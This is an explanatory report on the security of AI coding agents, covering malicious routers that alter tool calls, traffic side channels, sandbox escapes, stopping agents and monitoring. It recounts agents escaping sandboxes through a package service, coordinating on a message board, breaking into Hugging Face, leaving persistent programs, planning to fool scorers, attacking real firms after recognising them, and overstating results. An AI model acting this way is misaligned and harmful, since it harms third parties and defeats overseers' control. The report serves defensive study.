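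Many developers choose to connect through a third party, called a router or relay. They do this to reach several providers with one key, to have a fallback when one provider fails, to pay less, or to use models that a provider doesn't sell in their country. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu et al., 2026) explains how a router works. The router decrypts the request, chooses one of its own accounts with a provider, attaches that account's key and opens a second encrypted connection. TLS works correctly on both connections, but the router can read the whole exchange. Routers can also be chained. Crosley cites an example from the paper by Liu and colleagues in which a request passes through four companies and the developer knows only the first.

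Liu and colleagues bought access to 28 paid routers and collected 400 free ones. They ran a coding agent through each, executed its tool calls in a sandbox, and watched for suspicious activity. They also planted credentials in the traffic. One paid router and eight free ones altered tool calls so that the agent would run an attacker's command or install an attacker's package. Someone used planted Amazon cloud keys sent through 17 routers, and one router emptied a planted cryptocurrency wallet.

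Two of the routers that altered tool calls hid it by doing so only under certain conditions. One altered nothing during the first 50 requests, and the other acted only when the agent was running without human approval on a Rust or Go project. Other routers may have had triggers that the researchers never set off, so nine out of 428 is a minimum for this sample. However, most of the sample came from Chinese-language marketplaces and free lists, and the proportion among established companies could be much lower.

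Other operators also began sending their customers' traffic through the insecure relays that the researchers had set up. This traffic included 440 Codex sessions that exposed 99 credentials. In 401 of these sessions, Codex ran commands without asking for approval, so a dishonest operator would not have needed a hidden trigger.

In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 20 relays that sell access to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, and confirmed no injected code in 3,332 responses. The two studies are compatible, because Wu and colleagues chose relays with public prices, English websites and ordinary card or PayPal payments. They also sent separate, harmless requests without credentials, which might never have set off a trigger like the ones Liu and colleagues found.

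In the first round of tests, four relays returned tool calls even though the request had explicitly disabled tools. None did so in the second round, 11 to 18 days later. A harness that disables tools and assumes no tool call can arrive is therefore relying on every machine along the route. Wu and colleagues recommend that client software enforce the restriction itself.

Five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API did for identical requests. At one of them, the researchers could compare the reported count with their account balance and found they had paid for the extra tokens. The relay might have added hidden instructions to the input or merely inflated the count, and a customer can't tell which.

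The researchers also compared the relays' answers to factual questions with answers from the official APIs. Seven of the ten cheaper relays differed significantly for at least one model, compared with two of the ten that charged the same or more. With so few relays, the link to price is only suggestive ($p = 0.07$). The differences could come from a different model or from changed instructions or settings. A relay can also substitute models and still pass the test. In simulations where the smaller model GPT-6 Luna supplied a quarter of the answers sold as Astra's, the test detected the substitution only 4% of the time. A team might therefore test its harness with one model and unknowingly run it with another.

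### Gateways that hold the keys

An organisation can avoid relying on a third party's gateway by running its own, which can also keep model credentials out of the sandbox. NVIDIA's OpenShell, which runs agents in sandboxes, takes this approach. According to NVIDIA's *Inference Routing*, code in the sandbox sends a request to a local address, `inference.local`. The gateway removes any credential the code supplied, keeps only a few approved headers, and replaces the model name with the operator's choice. It then adds the real credential and forwards the request. It refuses any request that doesn't match a supported type.

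NVIDIA's *Which agent sandbox routes all inference to a local GPU backend* (2026) notes that a prompt injection cannot reveal the key, because the sandbox never receives the key or the real server's address. As with other proxies that add credentials, a planted script can still use the key without reading it, in this case by calling `inference.local` at the operator's expense. The gateway handles only traffic sent to that address. OpenShell treats a direct call to a model provider like any other outbound connection, so the operator has to block such calls in a separate network policy.

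Every sandbox on an OpenShell gateway shares one provider and one model. This makes it easy to replace a key, because running sandboxes pick up the change within about five seconds. An attacker who controlled the gateway's settings could redirect all the sandboxes' requests to another server just as quickly. That server could read the requests and return whatever tool calls the attacker wanted.

LiteLLM, an open-source gateway that many teams run themselves, illustrates this concentration of risk because it often holds keys for several providers. On 24 March 2026, someone published two malicious releases of it on PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages. They were available for about 40 minutes. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the attack probably began with a security scanner that its developers used in their build process. *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm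 1.82.8* (Willison, 2026) explains that the second release contained a credential stealer that ran as soon as someone installed the package, even if they never started the gateway. Customers who used LiteLLM's official Docker image were safe because it specified exact versions of its dependencies.

In August, LiteLLM disclosed a flaw in its code. Crosley reports that any logged-in user could make the gateway send its provider keys to an address of the user's choice, although the gateway was meant to let users use the keys without seeing them. The flaw arose because the gateway's list of forbidden settings was incomplete. OpenShell instead forwards only headers on an approved list, which is safer because any header the developers forget stays blocked.

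### What encrypted traffic reveals

Someone who can't decrypt the traffic can still measure it. TLS hides the contents of a message but adds only a roughly constant number of bytes, so

$$\text{encrypted size} = \text{original size} + C$$

When a server streams tokens one at a time or in small groups, an observer on the network can see packet sizes and the intervals between packets. McDonald and Bar Or, of Microsoft, tested whether this is enough to identify the topic of a conversation. They assumed the observer was an internet provider, a government or someone on the same Wi-Fi network.

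The researchers generated 100 ways of asking whether money laundering is legal. They sent each version 100 times to each of 28 models, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora, and recorded the encrypted replies. They then trained classifiers to recognise the topic from the sizes and timings of the encrypted data, keeping a fifth of the versions for testing.

The researchers' measure combines precision, the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic, with recall, the share of conversations about the topic that the classifier flags. The best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the 28 models. The lowest score was 71%, for an Amazon model. Random guessing would score 50%, according to the researchers.

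A real observer would usually be looking for something rare. For one target conversation among 10,000 others, McDonald and Bar Or project that on 17 models the classifier could find 5 to 20% of the targets with 100% precision. This projection is weaker than it sounds. If the classifier catches a share $r$ of the target conversations and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the others, its precision is

$$P = \frac{r}{r + 10{,}000f}$$

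For several models, the projected precision falls from 100% at a recall of 20% to 10.5% at a recall of 50%, which corresponds to an $f$ of about 1 in 2,350. A test set containing a fifth of the Quora questions would have about 2,340, so a single false alarm would explain the whole drop. If so, the perfect scores mean only that the classifier made no mistakes on a couple of thousand ordinary questions, too few to predict its performance on ten thousand. McDonald and Bar Or advise caution about these projections. The basic finding, that encrypted replies reveal their topic, doesn't depend on them.

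Providers can disguise the pattern by adding random padding, sending several tokens together, or inserting fake messages. For GPT-4o mini, one of the hardest models to protect, each method lowered the classifier's score by only about 3 to 5 percentage points, from around 98%. Fake messages also doubled or tripled the traffic. Sending at least five tokens at a time removed most of the risk for most of the other models in that test. OpenAI and xAI introduced fixes in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Some other providers declined, and some never responded. All the measurements predate the fixes.

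McDonald and Bar Or used single questions rather than agents. They expect longer conversations to reveal more but did not test them. An agent probably reveals more to an observer than a single question does, because its requests grow with its history and the pauses between them depend on how long its commands take.

### What the interface provides and what it lacks

An ordinary inference API over TLS provides some of the protection an agent needs without extra work, but most of that protection has to come from elsewhere.

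| Property | Does the interface provide it? | What has to be added |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders on the network can't read the contents | Yes, on each connection | Padding or larger batches of tokens, to disguise the topic |
| The harness reaches the right machine | Yes, but only the first one on the route | A direct connection, or a gateway whose operator has earned trust |
| Customers can't log in to the server or copy its weights | Yes, unless the software has a flaw | Prompt updates, and a network that keeps strangers away from the engine |
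| Only the account's owner can use the key | No | Spending limits, and storage outside the sandbox |
| The tool call is the one that the model produced | No | A provider's signature, or a gateway that can prove what code it runs |
| The tool call is safe to carry out | No | The harness's own rules, human approval and a sandbox |

The hardest property to add is proof that nobody has altered a tool call. Liu and colleagues used artificial examples to test defenses that a harness can run without the provider's help. A filter that allowed only downloads from approved sites and installations of approved packages stopped every straightforward attack but wrongly blocked 1% of harmless commands. Attackers who knew about the filter got past it every time. Software that looked for unusual tool calls caught 89% of straightforward attacks but about half of the disguised ones.

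Liu and colleagues therefore propose that providers sign their replies. The signature would cover the model's name, the tool call and a random number from the harness, so the harness could detect any change made along the way. According to Crosley, the researchers found no major provider that offers this. A signature wouldn't stop a router from stealing passwords, because the router reads the request before the provider has anything to sign.

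Xie and colleagues offer a solution that needs no cooperation from the provider. Their system, AEGIS, puts the part of a router that handles readable text inside an enclave, a region of a processor that the machine's owner can't read or alter. The processor's maker vouches for a fingerprint of the code in the enclave. Software on the client's side compares that fingerprint with the one for code that the client, or someone the client trusts, has inspected, and sends nothing until the two match. The trusted code is 851 lines long and adds about six milliseconds to each request. The router's owner still learns the size and timing of every message, so an attack like Whisper Leak remains possible. AEGIS also depends on the security of the processor, and physical attacks have extracted secrets from enclaves.

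Both proposals assume that the provider and its model can be trusted. An attacker who controlled the inference server could obtain valid signatures for malicious tool calls, and an enclave would deliver those calls unchanged. The same applies when the server is secure but a prompt injection has misled the model, because the model did produce the harmful command. A harness therefore has to check and confine every tool call, even one proven to come from the right model.

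## Containment: what separation limits and what it leaves open

Containment is a limit on what an agent's actions can affect. An agent that can change one project's files and nothing else is tightly contained. Containment does not depend on where the model runs. An agent whose model runs in a data centre on another continent may still be able to alter a whole company's systems, while an agent that shares a computer with its model may be unable to affect anything beyond that computer.

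Still, dividing an agent between machines looks as though it should help contain it. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. A model affects the world only through its output.
2. The output takes effect only where a harness or tool acts on it.
3. Those places have limited reach.
4. So the agent's effects are limited.

### Where the argument gets its force

A model acts almost entirely through the tokens it outputs, because running a model is arithmetic. Its only other effects are heat, power use and timing.

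The claim that a model's output takes effect only through the harness and its tools holds if "tool" is defined very broadly, but not otherwise. People and other agents may act on the output they read. A program that grades a session reads text the agent wrote. The inference engine also processes that text, and the flaws in vLLM and SGLang show that a malicious request can run commands there. A defender of this claim can add all of these to the list of places where output takes effect, but has to be sure the list is complete.

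Only the claim about reach implies any limit on what the agent can do. That limit depends on permissions, network rules and the quality of the software that the agent's commands can contact. The other two claims would be just as true of an agent with an administrator's login for every computer in a hospital.

Moving inference to a remote server does not restrict what an agent's commands can do. If a sandbox runs commands for a model on the same machine, and an engineer then moves the model to a data centre, the tool calls contain the same text and the commands keep the same permissions and connections.

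Reach can also extend much further than the permitted connections suggest. Isolated machines often have an allowlist, which is a list of the destinations they may contact. Let $D(x)$ be all the systems that $x$ can get to do something, through a connection, a credential or a software flaw. For a set of systems, let $D$ cover whatever any member can get to do something. The reach of a sandbox $s$ is then

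$$R(s) = D(s) \cup D(D(s)) \cup D(D(D(s))) \cup \cdots$$

An allowlist limits only which services code in the sandbox can contact directly. Even if the list names a single service, the code can reach the internet if it can get that service to contact the internet on its behalf. Reviewers can't detect this from the allowlist alone, because it depends on how the service responds to requests its designers never expected.

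### The package service at OpenAI

Between May and July 2026, agents at OpenAI escaped their sandboxes through a service of this kind. According to OpenAI's August technical report, each training or evaluation run had its own container, and network rules were meant to keep most containers off the public internet. The agents still had to install software, so OpenAI let the containers contact Artifactory, a package store it hosted itself using JFrog software. Many containers shared a credential for it. Some runs could also load web pages through a controlled cache.

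Some of the earliest attempts to misuse Artifactory came from training runs unrelated to hacking. On 8 May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using Google Drive files it couldn't reach. It tried to make Artifactory fetch them, which failed, but it left a file in the package store. On 12 May, another agent left a note there asking for a missing file. More agents found such notes and added their own, until the store became a message board for agents in separate containers. The shared credential let them write files, so they didn't need to exploit a software flaw.

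By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to make it contact outside addresses for them. A month later, agents used the shared credential and another flaw to gain administrator access during ExploitGym, an evaluation that tests whether a model can build a working attack on vulnerable software. OpenAI ran the evaluation without its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents created administrator accounts and installed plugins that ran commands inside Artifactory. On 4 July, the volume of their activity made the service unavailable.

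OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory, withdrew the shared credential from new runs and blocked the flaws it had found. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents were on the internet again.

On 9 July, an agent took control of the virtual machine around its container and tried to connect directly to the internet, but the network rules blocked it. The rules had to allow traffic to Artifactory because the agents needed packages, and the agent then got out that way, using a flaw in Artifactory that OpenAI hadn't known about.

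On 10 July, an agent found 14 working credentials for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in a public dataset. The next day, agents exploited flaws in how the company's servers processed uploaded datasets. By 13 July they had run commands on 41 of its production workers, gained administrator-level access to a cluster, and taken credentials, private data and four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's later reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions in four and a half days.

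Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research examined the agents' transcripts at OpenAI's offices. They counted roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on the July message board (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). About 700 of the agents took part in the attack. Many had impossible tasks and searched Hugging Face for clues about how the scoring program worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI found that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among them.

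The agents did not need to move the model's weights to do any of this. OpenAI's inference servers computed the output that directed the attack, including the commands that ran on Hugging Face's machines. Keeping the weights on a separate server protected OpenAI's property but did not protect Hugging Face from those commands.

The incident probably overstates how often an ordinary agent would try something like this. In preliminary tests, OpenAI found that its models compromised infrastructure less than 1% as often when they ran with the production Codex harness and system prompt. However, that setup doesn't reduce what a successful attempt can reach. The agent with the spreadsheet also shows that attempts can begin with ordinary office work.

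### Warnings and responses

OpenAI had several chances to act before the attack on Hugging Face began.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through Artifactory | Around this time, an internal team notices message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security tool detects a scan of the research network | Responders trace it to ExploitGym; on-call staff advise that stopping the run is not required |
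| 5 July | OpenAI investigates the Artifactory outage | Responders find unauthorised administrator access and take the service offline |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet through the rebuilt service | None until 19 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detects the intrusion and removes the attackers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack, with no known culprit | OpenAI asks the next day, as a customer, whether its data is affected |
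| 19 July | A security tool reports unusual activity linked to Artifactory | OpenAI begins stopping ExploitGym runs five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | The two companies connect their investigations |
| 25 July | – | OpenAI stops all training and inference for the model behind most of the attack |

The alert on 19 July concerned later activity inside OpenAI's own systems, so the attack on Hugging Face itself never triggered an OpenAI alert. OpenAI made the connection only when it contacted Hugging Face about the credentials. Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke them and learned that they had already been revoked.

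The response in early July fixed real problems, but after the rebuild the sandboxes could still contact a complicated service that could contact the internet. Blocking the known flaws left that route open to anyone who found a new flaw, and agents found one almost immediately.

### Internet access left on by mistake

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. The review found three incidents, across six runs, in which Claude had broken into a real organisation's systems. The earliest dated from April.

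These agents reached real systems without having to break out of their test environments. Anthropic's partner Irregular supplied the environments, which had live internet access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. According to the prompt, they had no internet access. Claude's task was to break into a fictional target and find a piece of secret information, and it treated the real systems it came across as part of the exercise.

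In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose website shared a name with the fictional one. It extracted credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of production data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, where it was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. In the last incident, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application.

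Anthropic began the review on 23 July, stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day, and notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. Neither of the two organisations it managed to reach had noticed the intrusion.

Six runs is about one in 23,500, but that rate is weak evidence of how well the environments would have contained an agent that was looking for a way out. Most runs presumably gave Claude little reason to look beyond the test environment, and a single run was enough to put malicious code on 15 computers.

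A false statement in a prompt can't block network access, and here it made matters worse by giving the models a reason to treat real targets as simulated. Mythos 5 recognised early on that publishing its package would be wrong on the real internet, but then concluded again that it was in a simulation. Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in all four runs that its target was real, but continued anyway. Only the internal research model stopped because it recognised that its target was real. Anthropic says this may be a sign that newer models behave better, but cautions against drawing conclusions from three uncontrolled incidents.

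Anthropic considers its case closer to a harness and operational failure than to a model alignment failure, and contrasts it with OpenAI's, where agents exploited a novel flaw. A test connection from inside Anthropic's environments would have revealed the open path before the first run, whereas OpenAI's sandbox could have blocked the same test as intended and still left the route through Artifactory open.

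The two cases have the same gap in protection, though. Anthropic ran its evaluations on dedicated infrastructure with no access to its sensitive internal systems or customer data. This protected Anthropic and its customers, but no similar boundary separated the agents from the three outside organisations.

### Breaking out of a container

Both companies' agents did their damage over the network, but a sandbox can also fail at the boundary between a container and its host machine. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain et al., 2026) introduces SandboxEscapeBench, a test of this boundary. Most of the researchers work at the UK government's AI Security Institute.

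The benchmark has 18 scenarios, each with a known weakness that the researchers built in. The model gets a shell inside a container and has to read a file on the host. The host is a virtual machine, so a model that escapes the container is still inside a sandbox. The researchers tell the model to escape but not which weakness is present. In the main experiment, each model made five attempts at each scenario, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

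| Difficulty | Scenarios | Typical weakness | Success of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 6 | Excessive permissions or an exposed control interface | High |
| 3 | 7 | A less obvious permission, or a known flaw in the kernel or container software | 40% each |
| 4–5 | 5 | A flaw that takes several stages or deep knowledge to exploit | 0% |

Misconfigured containers were easy to escape. The easiest scenarios include a container with full privileges and one that can change the host's settings, mistakes that Marchand and colleagues consider common in developer tools and hastily built agents. Opus 4.5 escaped in 44 of 90 attempts (49%), including 14 of 35 at difficulty 3 and none at the hardest levels, so it must have escaped in all 30 attempts at the easiest two. (The paper elsewhere gives its overall rate as 56%, without explaining the difference.) Many attempts cost only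 about a dollar.

Other models did much worse. Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in 18% of attempts and the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B in 16%. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 27%, compared with 50% for the older GPT-5. But GPT-5.2 stopped before using all its tokens in 92% of its failed attempts and sometimes refused the task, so its score may partly reflect early stopping and refusals rather than lack of ability.

The researchers soon tested newer models with 100 million tokens per attempt. Claude Mythos Preview escaped at least once in every scenario. It failed 14 times, and in each case the sandbox had stopped responding. If it also made 90 attempts, its success rate was 84%. Some of the improvement may come from the fortyfold larger token budget, since success had risen steadily with tokens in the earlier tests.

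These scores show that a capable model will often find a configuration mistake if one exists. They don't measure the chance that an agent will escape from a well-maintained system. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of such benchmarks, also notes that the weaknesses in the test systems are deliberate. Marchand and colleagues included no monitoring, used only known flaws, and left escapes from virtual machines out of scope.

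Such mistakes are hard to avoid, even for specialists. While developing the benchmark, the researchers found four unintended escape routes. Two relied on default login details in the software that managed the virtual machines.

### The case for stricter isolation

Security engineers can still defend isolation, because the isolation in these cases had gaps that engineers know how to close. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* takes this view of the Hugging Face attack, which it treats as new in speed and autonomy but familiar in technique. The remedies are therefore familiar too: isolating whatever executes code, giving each account as few permissions as possible, and using credentials that expire quickly.

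OpenAI's agents took over a customer's container at the cloud company Modal, through an application that required no login, and used it as a base for attacking Hugging Face. They had full control inside the container, but Modal confirmed that its platform and the isolation between customers remained intact. That isolation didn't prevent the attack on Hugging Face because the container could still contact the internet.

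*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends limits on system calls, read-only file systems, filtered network traffic and caps on computing resources. It also claims that no escape attempt at Anthropic or OpenAI had succeeded against "properly hardened environments". The book dates from June, after OpenAI's agents had first reached the internet. The claim could still be true if OpenAI's environment wasn't properly hardened, but if an escape is the only evidence of poor hardening, no one can use the claim to judge in advance whether a sandbox is safe.

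The measures that the companies and researchers propose are more useful, because each addresses a specific failure.

| Failure | Proposed measure |
|---|---|
| Sandboxes could use a shared service as a route out | Isolate, restrict or replace every service that sandboxes can contact; OpenAI removed Artifactory from the affected environment |
| Blocking direct internet access left indirect access open | Give high-risk runs neither kind, apart from a cached web service for workflows that need it |
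| An agent controlled the machine around its container | Run the code in virtual machines, and enforce network limits again at the level of the cluster |
| A compromised service could open new connections | Use gateways and firewalls that the workloads and services cannot change |
| Nobody knew that internet access was on | Test every network path before a run, and monitor the logs during it |
| Containers had excessive permissions or outdated software | Remove the permissions and install updates promptly |

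Marchand and colleagues report that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre recommends virtual machines as a bare minimum, with containers inside them to remove unnecessary privileges. After the attack, OpenAI required virtual machines for all workloads in the affected environment and at first denied them any outbound network access.

Several layers help only if they fail separately. Suppose an agent has probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$ of getting past two independent layers, and probability $q$ of finding a route through a shared service that bypasses both. Its chance of escape is

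$$P = q + (1-q)\,p_1p_2$$

If, for illustration, $p_1$, $p_2$ and $q$ are all 1%, the two layers alone would let through one agent in 10,000, but the shared service raises the figure to about one in 100. A third layer around the container would barely change it. Securing or removing services like Artifactory therefore helps more than adding layers that an agent can bypass through the same service.

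Running many agents also makes containment harder. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July experiments, and an agent that found a way out of its sandbox could post it for the others, so a sandbox that almost always holds may not be good enough.

Strict isolation also limits what an agent can do. OpenAI had allowed package and web access because some tasks needed it. Engineers can often supply everything an evaluation needs in advance and run it with no outside connection. But a deployed agent that updates a website or answers customers' email has to affect systems outside its sandbox, so engineers can only limit its access to what the job requires.

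### Stopping an agent by refusing inference

Separation also lets an operator stop an agent even if its sandbox fails. An agent needs new model output on every turn, so whoever runs the inference server can stop it by refusing its requests. An agent that has taken over its sandbox, or even the machine running its harness, might disable a stop button there, but it can't force a separate inference server to answer.

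The July attack offers some support. Wijk and colleagues found that many agents' runs had ended by the morning of 12 July, including those of all the central coordinators they identified. Activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply, although a lack of useful results also contributed to the drop. The attack continued at a lower level until the next day. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the last recorded action came after Hugging Face's security team had cut network access.

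To stop an agent this way, someone first has to know which requests to refuse. Hugging Face could see the attack but didn't know which model was behind it, and OpenAI, which ran the model, didn't know it was attacking Hugging Face. Even after the two companies had shared information, finding every copy took time. OpenAI's staff reported by 23 July that they had shut down all workloads using the model's family, but on 29 July they found and shut down another version. OpenAI is now building tools to halt runs by workload, type of agent or task. A commercial provider serving many customers can use an API key to narrow the search only to an account.

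Containment also depends on someone deciding to act. On 27 June, responders knew that agents in an ExploitGym evaluation were using Artifactory to exchange messages and as a route into the network. OpenAI controlled the model, the harness and the evaluation, and could have stopped the run that day. The on-call staff advised that this wasn't required, and the agents continued for another week, until Artifactory failed.

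Stopping that run might not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which came from new runs that started on 8 July and used a different flaw. To prevent it, OpenAI would have had to suspend such evaluations until it understood how agents were getting out. But the decision not to stop the run let a known intrusion continue and delayed the investigation that eventually uncovered the administrator accounts.

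Under OpenAI's new policy, responders who receive a severe alert are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also working on automatic shutdown for cases where nobody responds. Speed matters because agents can extend their access within hours. On 11 July, agents obtained a key to Hugging Face's private network about four hours after they first ran a command on its servers. On 19 July, OpenAI took five and a half hours to go from the first alert to stopping runs.

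Refusal also works only if the agent has no other model to use. When Hugging Face's investigators asked commercial models to analyse the attack, the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack code. The investigators then switched to GLM-5.2, a model with published weights, and completed the analysis on their own machines.

An agent's harness holds the conversation, so it could make a similar switch, but it would lose any encrypted reasoning and the replacement model might be less capable. Running a large model also takes expensive hardware, so a runaway agent would probably find it easier to use a stolen key for another provider's API. OpenAI reports no case of its agents doing this, but they could have tried with internet access and stolen credentials.

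Refusing inference stops new output from the model, but programs that agents have already installed can keep running. On Hugging Face's servers, agents had installed a program that checked for new commands every five seconds. When it started on a server, it also uploaded temporary credentials without waiting for instructions. Wijk and colleagues describe programs that agents set up to send information about the scoring system back to the message board after the agents had stopped running. Such programs can't adapt without a model, but they can still copy data or keep a connection open.

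Accounts and keys last longer still. The administrator accounts that agents created in Artifactory on 26 June didn't need any agent to keep running. On 9 July, agents obtained access tokens that were valid for a year. On 19 July, agents using a different model found signing-key material that earlier agents had left in Artifactory's storage, and used it to make themselves administrators again. Refusing every request from the first model would not have stopped them. In the 20 July cleanup, OpenAI's responders had to remove 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disable 311 repositories that agents had used for messages.

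## Monitoring: what each machine can see

An operator can't stop an agent's misbehaviour if it goes unnoticed. Monitoring means collecting records of what an agent does and checking them, with software or by eye, for actions its operator wouldn't want. The contents of those records depend on the vantage point, the place in the system where someone collects them, because each machine handles a different part of the agent's work. Different organisations often run the different machines.

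| Vantage point | What an observer there can read | What the observer can't tell | Usual operator | Could the agent's own code alter the records? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference server | Each request's full input and output, the model's reasoning, and its activations | Whether tool results are true, what the user intends, what happens between requests or at other providers | Model provider | Only by breaking into the provider's systems |
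| Gateway | Inputs and outputs in readable form, and which key or team sent them | Any reasoning the provider withholds or encrypts, and traffic that bypasses the gateway | The deploying company, or a third-party router | Only by breaking into the gateway |
| Harness | The user's request, every tool call and result, approvals and rule checks | What a command does while it runs, and whether the right model wrote it | Developer, or provider if hosted | Yes, if commands run on the same machine; otherwise only through a flaw or an over-powerful tool |
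| Execution environment | Programs started, files opened, data before encryption | What the user asked for, and why the model issued the command | Developer, customer or provider | Yes, for records kept inside it; sensors on the host are harder to reach |
| Network | The destination, time and size of each connection | The contents of encrypted traffic, and which agent sent it if several share an address | Whoever runs the data centre or cloud account | Only by breaking into the network equipment |

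Activations are the intermediate numbers a model computes while it processes each token. They exist only on the inference server, so only the server's operator can monitor them. That operator also has the best access to the chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers or calls a tool. As the Codex example showed, a customer's harness may receive only a summary and an encrypted copy. A company that monitors its own agents therefore often sees less of the model's reasoning than the provider does.

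### One upload in five sets of records

Suppose a developer asks an agent to send a test report to a contractor. The harness runs on the company's server, a gateway connects the harness to the model provider, and commands run in a separate sandbox. The agent has put the report in an archive and now uploads it to a file-sharing site.

1. At the inference server, the upload first appears as text: some reasoning, then a tool call with the archive's name and the site's address. Nothing has left the sandbox. The provider has the archive's contents only if an earlier command printed them.
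2. The gateway's log contains the same tool call and identifies the team whose key paid for it.
3. The harness log connects the call to the developer's request. It also shows whether a rule allowed the upload or a person approved it.
4. In the sandbox, a sensor can record the upload program starting, the file it opens and the data it reads. Nothing there explains the purpose.
5. The network log shows a connection to the file-sharing site and 2 megabytes going out. Encryption hides the contents.
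6. The upload program prints a success message. The harness adds it to the conversation, and it reaches the inference server with the next request.

Now suppose the archive also contains the customer database, and 400 megabytes go out. The tool call, approval and success message are unchanged, though an earlier command that built the archive might reveal the difference. The network log records the size of the upload, but a reader needs the harness log to know that the developer asked for a test report, which should be far smaller.

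Comparing records from two places can reveal something that neither reveals alone. OpenAI now does this for sensitive workloads. It explained in October 2026 that the last automated stage of its monitoring system checks an agent's transcript against network logs and other measurements before deciding whether to alert a person.

### Does the inference server see everything?

If an organisation could monitor only one machine, the inference server would be a strong choice. Every tool call originates there, and a harness that resends the whole history gives the server a complete record of the session so far. An agent can't bypass the server, which generates its next output. The model's reasoning can also reveal its plans openly. In the July transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found agents that planned in plain words to fake evidence for an automated scorer and showed no interest in disguising their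 reasoning.

The server has only second-hand information about what happens outside it. Its log contains the command that the model proposed and whatever text the harness later sent back. If the harness blocked or changed the command without reporting it, or invented the result, the log would be wrong. The log also doesn't record what a program does while it runs without calling the model. For example, one tool call can start a script that copies files for six hours, and the server receives nothing more until the harness returns the script's output, if it ever does.

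The purpose of a request is even harder to determine, because a company testing its own defences and a criminal attacking that company may send identical requests to scan a network. The provider can look for clues in the rest of the conversation, but the person who runs the harness writes much of it and can lie.

A provider also sees only the part of a task that is sent to it. A harness can use models from several companies, so a provider that receives a harmless-looking request cannot connect it with a suspicious one sent to another provider. One person can also hold several accounts. A router mixes many customers' traffic under its own accounts, so the provider may not know which requests belong together.

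### GTG-1002, where the attackers ran the harness

A 2025 spying campaign was a test of what a provider can detect from the inference side alone. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, November 2025) attributes it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which Anthropic calls GTG-1002. The attackers built a framework around Claude Code and connected it to hacking tools. They chose the targets, ran the harness and controlled the machines where the commands executed, so Anthropic could see only the traffic to its model.

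The group targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a handful. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. The operators exploited the provider's ignorance of their purpose. They gave Claude small technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own, and falsely told it that it worked for a real security firm and was helping to test defences.

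Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September because the activity was so sustained. Over the next ten days it investigated, banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. The attackers had developed the harness and operated the sandbox themselves, so only the model provider and the victims could have noticed the attack.

However, some intrusions had succeeded before Anthropic detected them, and Anthropic acknowledged that it could observe only the use of Claude. It named no victims, which makes its account hard for outsiders to check. According to its report, Claude also overstated its results, for instance by claiming to have credentials that didn't work. A count of break-ins based on the transcripts alone would therefore have included some that never happened, and the reliable evidence of a successful intrusion was on the victims'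 machines.

### The monitor that was not running

OpenAI was much better placed to monitor its agents when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, because it ran the model, the harness, the sandboxes and the network. But its chain-of-thought monitoring had focused on employees' use of coding agents, and OpenAI had not extended it in the same way to research workloads. Its monitors for misaligned behaviour (behaviour that departs from what the developer intends) were not active in the cybersecurity evaluations where the attack began.

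The alerts that reached responders in June and July came from infrastructure instead, such as alerts about the network scan and the package service's failure. These alerts can show that something odd is happening on a machine, but someone then has to work out why. Much of the explanation was already in the agents' reasoning, which no monitor was reading.

In its August report, OpenAI claimed that its current chain-of-thought monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. By 29 October, when it published *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), the company had replayed the recorded behaviour with its new monitors running. The monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the breach, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions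 during training*.

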